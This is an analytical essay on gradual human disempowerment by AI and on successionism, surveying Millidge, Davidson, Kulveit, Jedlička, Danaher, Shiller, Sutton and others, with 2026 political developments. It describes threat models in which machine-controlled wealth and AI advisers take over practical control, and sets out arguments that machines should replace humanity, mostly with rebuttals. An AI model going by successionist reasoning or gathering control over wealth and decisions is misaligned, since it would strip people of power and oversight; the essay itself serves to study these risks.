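In January 2025, months before Davidson's reply, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that ownership would not protect people. His essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humanity to Europe's landowning aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, and within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. Millidge emphasises that this happened peacefully in many countries.

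The aristocrats owned farmland, but the growth came from factories, mines and railways. Millidge argues that investors today may not avoid this mistake by buying index funds, because these mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a changing economy goes to new ones. Shareholders also know far less about a company than its managers do. If AI systems ran the company faster than its owners could follow, the owners might lose practical control well before they lost their shares.

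Some of the best investments are already closed to ordinary savers. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, but an American cannot do so through a workplace pension. Access can widen when a company goes public, as Anthropic had filed to do by November 2026, but private investors had by then benefited from years of growth.

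Millidge also calculates that if existing owners capture 99% of the wealth in each round of growth and newcomers take 1%, the owners' share would halve in 69 rounds. He thinks existing owners have probably captured less than 50% in practice, and at 50% their share would fall to an eighth in three rounds. But his calculation assumes that none of the lost wealth returns to them. If humans lost 1% of their share to machines each round and taxes returned 10% of the machines' share, the human share would settle at about 91%.

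Some readers of the essay pointed out that the heirs of the British nobility are still rich. Others said this ignores the many noble families elsewhere who lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Neither point weakens Millidge's argument much, because his claim is about shares of wealth and power, and he expects many people to live better than before.

Another reader's stronger objection was that the aristocrats had no loyal industrialists. People with AI systems that reliably worked for them would be like aristocrats who had 90% of the capital and also had 90% of the industrialists devoted to making them richer. The comparison therefore works best if AI systems are not loyal, and Davidson already agrees that people should worry about that case.

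Kulveit replied to Davidson that people own shares and land only as long as a state enforces their claims, so those who live on property depend on the state's goodwill. Davidson answered that this is already true. But losing property would be worse for people whose labour has no value. A worker whose savings disappear can still earn a living, and they could not. They would also have less to bargain with, because they could not strike.

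### How a 1% share could become half

Suppose machines control 1% of all wealth and humans control 99%. Machine-controlled wealth grows by 20% a year and human-controlled wealth by 15%. The two are equal after *t* years, when

1 × 1.20ᵗ = 99 × 1.15ᵗ, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.20 / 1.15) ≈ 108.

If machine-controlled wealth grew by 30% a year instead, it would reach half of the total in about 37 years. If it grew by 15%, the same as the rest, it would stay at 1%. The starting share matters much less than the assumption that machine-controlled wealth keeps growing faster than the rest. Starting with 0.1% instead of 1% would delay the first result by only 54 years.

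That gap might arise because machines found investments that people could not understand or were not allowed to buy, as Millidge suggests. Alternatively, both might earn 20% while people spent part of their returns on living expenses. The second explanation would weaken with time, because after 108 years of 15% growth human-controlled wealth would be about 3.6 million times larger, and people would have trouble spending so much. The example also shows that people can be disempowered relative to machines without being disempowered in absolute terms, since they lose control of half of all wealth while becoming far richer.

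A government could close the gap by taxing machine-controlled wealth. An annual tax of about 4% would bring its growth down from 20% to 15%, and a tax of about 11.5% would bring it down from 30% to 15%. Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital to limit inequality among humans, and the same tax would work here. It would have to be worldwide because wealth could otherwise move to whichever country taxed it least. But people might no longer have enough influence to get such a tax passed.

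The example also begins with machines already in control of 1%. Davidson doubts that competition would lead to this, because an owner can let an AI system trade without supervision and still keep the profits. But control can shift to the system even if ownership doesn't, since an owner who never looks at the account and always follows the system's advice has only legal control of the wealth.

### Whether people would fight back

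In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the main flaw in the gradual disempowerment scenario is that few people fight back. He finds plenty of reinforcing feedback in the scenario, where each loss of influence makes the next one easier, but no corrective feedback, where a loss provokes people into reversing it. He calls this technological determinism, the outlook that Winner examined in *Autonomous Technology*.

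Jedlička expects people whose living depends on AI companies to defend the companies, and people who have lost jobs or independence to organise against them. The outcome would differ between the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. He also thinks the conflict could start early. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives.

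The charge that these writers overlook resistance is partly unfair, and the main disagreement is over whether resistance would succeed. Christiano's *What failure looks like* predicted "significant populist pushes for reform", but expected them to be poorly aimed and any state that slowed down sharply to fall behind its rivals. Duvenaud told Wiblin that every politician would promise to protect people's jobs but none would have a workable way to slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether social systems could correct one another, but say little about organised opposition.

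Jedlička's historical cases of workers resisting machines had different outcomes. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of troops, and the machines stayed in use. Farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 had more success. Many were imprisoned or transported to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale.

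Film and television writers in Hollywood had more success in 2023. After a 148-day strike, they won a contract that let studios use AI but not require writers to use it. They won because the studios needed scripts. Strikes are one of the best ways people can resist being replaced, but they work only while employers depend on the strikers. They therefore become less effective as people become less useful and have more reason to resist. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, resistance should work best early on, while institutions still depend on them.

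Jedlička accepts that a revolt could fail and strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for years or decades before unrest interrupted them.

### Resistance to AI in 2026

By the end of 2026, opposition to AI had become an ordinary part of US politics. Candidates of both parties in November's midterm elections campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

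According to the news site Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to sway votes in the election outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups campaigning for AI safety did well. That counts against the idea that companies can simply turn economic power into political power, at least for now.

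As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would let the government block dangerous models, a more direct means of control than Duvenaud expected politicians to have. None had become law, and any bill would normally need President Trump's signature. Politicians have responded to voters' complaints, as Jedlička would expect, but nothing has yet slowed automation, as Duvenaud predicted.

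The companies' own efforts to influence the law also met resistance. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, and it would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company then said it would rewrite the provision on state laws. Public criticism had made a company retreat on one point in its attempt to shape the rules for its own industry, but only because the bill had leaked.

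On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

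Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a response to expected dangers, much like the anticipatory reactions Jedlička describes. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic was also in a good position to delay for six weeks, because its best public model ranked first at the time. A delay long enough for a rival to overtake the company would be a harder test of the claim that companies lose out to competitors when they show restraint.

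The pause is also weak evidence about the influence of people in general. A few executives decided when to stop and will decide when to resume, and they were concerned with security and misuse, not with whether citizens keep a say. This fits Davidson's picture of power held by a small group better than it fits one in which nobody is in charge.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, think human institutions will be harder to displace than these arguments suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They expected people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. But studies have found that people are poor at checking machines that are generally reliable, so such jobs may not always give them much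 control.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling for larger reforms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will probably keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They describe the belief that superintelligence would sweep aside all obstacles as technological determinism, and say that many heads of AI companies hold it. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

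Their argument works well against a sudden takeover, but slow adoption alone would not prevent a gradual one. A bank might take twenty years to hand its lending decisions to machines and still end up with nobody able to make them. Slow adoption does give people time to notice the change and keep alternatives open. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals before Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That delay would matter less if Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly organisations change.

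## Whether obsolescence or replacement would be a loss

Kulveit, Davidson and Jedlička disagree about whether people will lose their influence, but all assume that losing it would be bad. Danaher thinks a society could welcome obsolescence. A few philosophers and AI researchers go further and hold successionism, the view that it would be good or right for suitable machines to take humanity's place. A person could accept one of these views and reject the other. For instance, they might be glad to stop working but still want people to exist in a thousand years.

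### Sparrow's "enhanced rat race"

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) describes in unusual detail how obsolescence could spoil a life, though the people he describes fall behind other people rather than machines. He supposes that technologies for improving bodies and brains advance about as fast as phones, so that an enhancement looks clumsy after five years and embarrassing after ten. Anyone who used a drug or a powered exoskeleton could switch to a better one. But parents can edit an embryo's genes only once, and some brain implants may work only if surgeons fit them while a child's brain is still adapting.

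Sparrow expects five kinds of harm. People now spend 20 or 30 years near their peak relative to everyone else. That period would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which younger rivals would shut them out of good jobs and positions of power. They would regret not having waited for the next enhancement and envy those who got it. Longer lives would mean more years of being outdated, and children would be out of date before they could use their gifts. As in the Sudoku example, comparison with others would spoil even what people valued for its own sake. Contentment with one's limits would make all this easier to bear, but the project of enhancement depends on rejecting that contentment.

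Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, argues that obsolescence caused by gene editing would differ from ageing, which happens to everyone in the same way, and from having outdated skills, which people can renew. Edited genes would carry something like a model year, and people would rank one another by it as they rank products.

Some people with medical implants have already had a similar experience. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight, which was short of money, stopped supporting the artificial retinas it had supplied to more than 350 blind people. If a device failed, its owner could lose the restored vision and be left with a useless implant in the eye.

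People might accept enhancements that leave them all worse off. Suppose an enhancement is worth 3 points a year in itself, being ahead of most people adds 5, and being behind them subtracts 5. Someone who has it for sixty years, and is ahead for five and behind for fifty-five, ends with 180 + 25 − 275 = −70. Someone who refuses it while everybody else accepts is behind for all sixty years and ends with −300. Each person therefore does better by accepting, although everyone would get zero if nobody could have it. Sparrow therefore thinks a society might sensibly ban enhancements that people cannot update. But if the enhancement were itself worth 5 points a year, as protection from dementia might be, the total would be +50 and a ban would do harm.

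The argument also depends on rapid progress. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a reply to Sparrow in Bioethics Today, objects that such progress is speculative. Sparrow has doubts about it himself, and argues only that people who look forward to rapid progress should also expect the obsolescence that comes with it.

### Danaher's case for welcoming obsolescence

Danaher replies that people are much more likely to fall behind machines than behind enhanced humans, and that falling behind machines would hurt less. He compares a factory that closes because nobody wants its product with one that dismisses half its workers for performing badly. Workers at the first factory have all lost the same thing for the same reason and can sympathise with each other, while those at the second are likely to resent one another.

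People seem to mind comparisons with their peers. In a 2012 study that Sparrow cites, researchers told University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than the median for their unit became less satisfied, while those who earned more became no happier.

Solidarity is less certain. After the textile mill that supported the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the unemployed villagers. The villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read, and they took less part in clubs and politics. More of them reported neighbours for earning money while claiming benefits. They were also very poor, so the study doesn't show how people without jobs would behave if they had a good income.

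Danaher also thinks that failing to meet a society's standards can free people. He quotes Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, an eighteenth-century French writer, who found that old age released women from "the tyranny of opinion". Most people today have to make themselves employable. If nobody needed their labour, they could decide how to live.

Danaher's most extreme example is a young man in Nazi Germany who is unfit for military service and so escapes the pressure to fight for a murderous cause. Danaher adds the condition that the regime humanely treats people it cannot use. This condition matters because being useless frees people only if those with power over them choose to leave them alone. The actual regime murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients in gas chambers between January 1940 and August 1941, after years of propaganda about what such people cost the state.

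Danaher recommends a "culture of obsolescence", which would stop valuing people mainly for what they contribute and would encourage activities worth doing for their own sake. He borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that each practice has its own goods and virtues. A chess player can learn to be decisive and gracious even though a program plays better. MacIntyre also held that an activity has to make sense within a person's life and community. Someone who believes that only paid work counts will get little from chess, so Danaher wants to change what people believe as well as give them free time. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, a shorter reply to Sparrow, he suggests that even enhancement could serve such a culture if people used it to become more playful instead of more productive.

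### Albert the surgeon

Danaher tests his view on an imaginary man called Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens and trains for twenty years. Just as he finishes, a robot appears that operates far better than he can. Albert seems to have chosen surgical skill as his own standard, so being freed from other people's standards would not console him.

Danaher admits that this is bad for Albert, but replies that Albert chose from the careers his society offered, and probably grew up believing that a successful career was the main route to happiness. Albert might have wanted something else in a different culture.

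That shows how a society could produce fewer people who are disappointed like Albert, but not that these people would lose nothing. A weak move at chess harms nobody, but it would be wrong for Albert to operate for the pleasure of using his skill if the robot would treat the patient more safely. He could practise on a simulator, but he wanted to cure people. Firefighters, teachers and many scientists also get much of their satisfaction from doing something that other people need.

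Even if children could grow up without wanting to be needed, as they now grow up without seriously expecting to be knights, they might still be worse off without it. People often stop wanting things because they have no hope of getting them. The loss would be serious but not total, because some ways of being needed would survive. For example, a child usually wants its own father rather than the best available one.

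### Leisure without power

A more serious objection is that Danaher's remedy gives people leisure but not power. His culture would no longer expect people to contribute to politics, among other things. Yet somebody has to watch whoever pays their incomes, whether a government, a few owners or a system of machines. After two generations of games and friendships, people might lose their votes and then their incomes, and have no experience of organising to get them back.

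Danaher has written about part of this danger. He earlier worried that automation would turn people into "moral patients", who receive the benefits of technology but do not shape the world. In the paper on obsolescence, he suggests that mastering a difficult game can still develop a person's ability to act. It can, but skill at a game does not give anyone more say over public decisions such as taxation.

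People can have both leisure and power, as Europe's aristocrats did while they owned the land and commanded the troops. Obsolete people would need some equivalent source of power, such as property they controlled and elections that could remove a government, and a culture that valued chess and friendship would not provide either.

Danaher adds that if obsolescence is inevitable, people would do better to embrace it than to rage against it. That is sensible advice about things nobody can change, such as growing old. But if obsolescence is avoidable, embracing it makes it more likely.

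### The moral case for machine successors

The American philosopher Eric Dietrich argues in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) that the best thing people could do for themselves and for the rest of life on Earth is to build intelligent machines and then die out. He says that humans are causing a mass extinction, and cites estimates that up to a fifth of all species could disappear within thirty years. He also argues that people abuse, rape and discriminate against one another because of evolved tendencies, so better education will not stop this behaviour. He thinks machines could keep what is good about humanity, including its art and science, without these tendencies.

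Both reasons are weaker than he suggests. Conservationists have documented only about 900 extinctions since 1500, although the true number must be higher because they have assessed a small minority of species. Evolved tendencies also respond to circumstances. England had around 20 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the fourteenth century and has about 1 today, and evolution could not have caused that fall so quickly. Engineers also don't know how to copy only the good parts of humanity. Today's leading AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, including the cruel parts, and developers then try to train out the bad behaviour.

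Dietrich gives more attention to the objection that such machines would never feel awe. According to this objection, they would inherit a finished scientific view of the world and would never have believed that thunder was a god, so they might produce no art and no deep science. His reply, which assumes that the machines would be conscious, is that they would still face the unsolved problems of philosophy and would wonder, as people do, why they were conscious.

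Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes a more careful argument, which does not depend on people being wicked.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness.
2. They will find it fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
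4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial lives, and do so more efficiently.
5. So people should arrange for humanity to die out and leave its resources to artificial creatures.

Derek Shiller defends the third step by starting from the common belief that it would be wrong to get rich by ruining the climate for people in 2200. The polluters would not have made those people worse off, because under a different energy policy different couples would have met and those people would never have been born. The wrong must therefore be choosing a worse future over a better one. If so, Shiller argues, it is hard to see why people would be free to turn down a much better future when choosing it would require little sacrifice.

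Under his conditions, nobody may impose the change by force, nobody needs to commit suicide, and people may keep the right to have children. Humanity would dwindle over generations, living comfortably alongside its successors, and a token population could remain for the sake of diversity. In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much. Dietrich, by contrast, wanted humans to disappear partly so that those animals could live in peace.

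Shiller's third step justifies too much. Suppose the people of one country were reliably much happier than their neighbours and used less land and energy. By the same reasoning, the neighbours should stop having children so that the happier people could take over their territory. Shiller calls replacing humanity "the good and decent thing", but hardly anyone would say that about replacing a less happy nation, so a future's value seems to depend on more than how well its inhabitants live.

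The fourth step weakens as machines become more capable. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could operate in space would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet to people.

### Sutton, Faggella and inevitability

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded for a Shanghai conference in July 2023, he said succession from humans to AI was inevitable. He accepted that AIs could "displace us from existence", but concluded that "we should not resist succession".

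In a 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gave four reasons for expecting this. He argued that no government or organisation can make humanity act as one, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

The last claim is the most doubtful, because power also depends on law, property and force. The lack of a world government makes AI hard to stop, but rival states ended atmospheric nuclear tests without one.

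Even if Sutton were right on all four points, he would have shown only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Death is inevitable too, and doctors are still right to postpone it. He treats the question of value separately, telling Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. But parents' pride depends on what their children do, and few would be proud of children who displaced them from existence. In September 2025 Sutton told another Shanghai audience that fear of AI was "exaggerated" and was being stoked by people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). That some people may well benefit from the fear does not make it unfounded.

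Shiller, by contrast, argues that replacement would be better but does not predict it. There would be little point in urging people to choose it if they had no choice.

Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market research firm, supports succession only by a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. He thinks it would have to be conscious and to keep developing new powers. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea for about a hundred guests in a San Francisco mansion. He told *WIRED* that the group favoured, if anything, slowing AI down to make sure it was heading in the right direction. His definition does not settle who would judge the successor, so a machine that satisfied Faggella might appal most of the people it replaced.

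Successionism has had some influential supporters. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and called Elon Musk "speciesist" for worrying about humans. Such stories don't show how common the view is among AI researchers or anyone else.

### Whether the successors would be conscious

If the successors had no experiences, nobody would be there to enjoy the better future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, compared with only 3% for the systems of the time.

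The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski distinguishes intelligence from spirit (*Geist*). The title of his book *Die vierte Kränkung* ("The Fourth Humiliation", 2026) refers to Sigmund Freud, who said that three scientific discoveries had hurt human vanity: Copernicus's that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin's that people and apes share ancestors, and his own that the conscious mind is not in charge. Safranski thinks AI is the fourth humiliation because it shows that intelligence does not make humans special.

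Safranski thinks "living spirit" makes humans special. In an interview summarised in Krone's *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, he says that human intelligence belongs to a body, so every thought comes with moods and memories. He counts mathematics and chess as "dead spirit" and is content to leave them to machines. He admits that some of human mental life is just as mechanical, including much of what people say.

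This gives people a good reason not to feel diminished when they lose at chess, but it does not show that machines could never have living spirit. A Bloomberg column in Mint calls it presumptuous to assume they couldn't, since scientists are only beginning to understand consciousness. According to Watson's *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten*, Safranski quotes ChatGPT's statement that it cannot suffer, marvel or die. The statement is poor evidence, because developers can train a chatbot to claim or deny having feelings.

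People who build AI systems disagree about how special human minds are. Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* describes a 2026 panel at which Jackson Kernion of Anthropic said the human mind is "not different in kind" from a monkey's or a reptile's. Ken Archer of Microsoft thought reason sets the human mind apart.

The uncertainty is a strong argument against replacing humanity soon. In Agar's wager about uploading, only one patient's life was at risk, but a mistake here would remove everyone who could correct it. A defender of Shiller might reply that if artificial creatures could have a hundred times as much well-being as humans, even a modest chance that they were conscious would justify the gamble. That is not a reason to gamble now, because if the successors would flourish for a million years, waiting a century to learn more would take up only a ten-thousandth of that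 time. Shiller thinks it reasonable to believe that people could never know whether a machine was conscious. In that case the wait would never end, because there would always be a danger of replacing humanity with machines that were not conscious.

### What people now alive could refuse

Shiller's ban on force makes his proposal almost impossible to carry out, because voluntary extinction would need everyone to agree in every generation. If 99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people agreed to have no children, that would leave 82 million others, about the population of Germany. If they and their descendants had three children per couple, they would restore today's numbers in about 340 years.

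Sutton's version has no such protection, because AIs could displace people without their agreement. Having a better use for someone's resources does not normally give anyone the right to take them. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients.

The last generation might also suffer if people draw meaning from the thought that others will come after them. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that they do, and that artificial beings could provide this continuity. If he is right, artificial successors would make extinction easier for the last generation to bear. That would be a reason to create them, but it wouldn't be a reason to stop having human children.

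### Williams on taking humanity's side

Rights protect people who exist, but they do not explain why anyone should want humans to exist in a thousand years if something better could replace them. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could favour humans simply because they are human. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006 after his death, he answered critics who compare this preference with racism. Racists usually have to claim that other races are stupid or dangerous, because a person's race does not by itself explain why anyone should treat them worse, whereas people understand "it's a human being" as a reason without further explanation. Williams thought that nothing, including humanity, is important to the universe, and that people can only care about things from a human point of view.

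Williams imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who come to manage the Earth and conclude that it would be better to remove its human inhabitants. Some people might be persuaded and want to help. Williams thought the only question left to ask these people was "Which side are you on?"

This directly opposes Shiller, who treats attachment to one's species as a bias like attachment to one's sex or race. The difficulty for Williams is that nationalists ask the same question, and many of them feel no need for further reasons either. His argument works better as a defence of limited loyalty. Parents may save money for their own daughter without thinking her better than other children, but they may not rob other children to do it. In the same way, people may want humanity to continue without thinking it superior to every possible machine, but they would still have to take into account the suffering of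 any conscious machines that came to exist.

### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that people already belittle humanity when they call machines superhuman. She recalls a conference in September 2023 where she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI, how a machine without empathy or self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He interrupted to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

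Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. Vallor objects that people do not call aeroplanes or cheetahs superhuman for being faster than any runner. She argues that the word suggests a being like Superman, who loves and grieves as well as flies, so applying it to a machine with no inner life implies that love and grief were never an important part of being human. She makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work and so leaves out playing with one's children. Anders had likewise thought that people were learning to judge themselves by the standards of their products.

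The word "superhuman" may do less harm than Vallor fears. Someone who calls a chess program superhuman usually means only that it beats everyone at chess, and Bengio uses the term to warn people about AI, not to recommend it as a successor. Vallor also asserts that AI is "dark inside" without arguing for it at length. Her criticism applies better to Sutton, who expects power to go to the most intelligent, than to Shiller, who compares beings by how well their lives go and would count love and grief as part of that.

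Vallor also disagrees with Danaher about what people should do. Danaher would have them care less about contributing, whereas Vallor wants machines to take over tax forms and dangerous clean-up work while people go on teaching, making art and holding governments to account. Her approach would preserve more human influence, but wherever a machine could do better at the work she leaves to people, keeping a person in the job would mean accepting a worse result.
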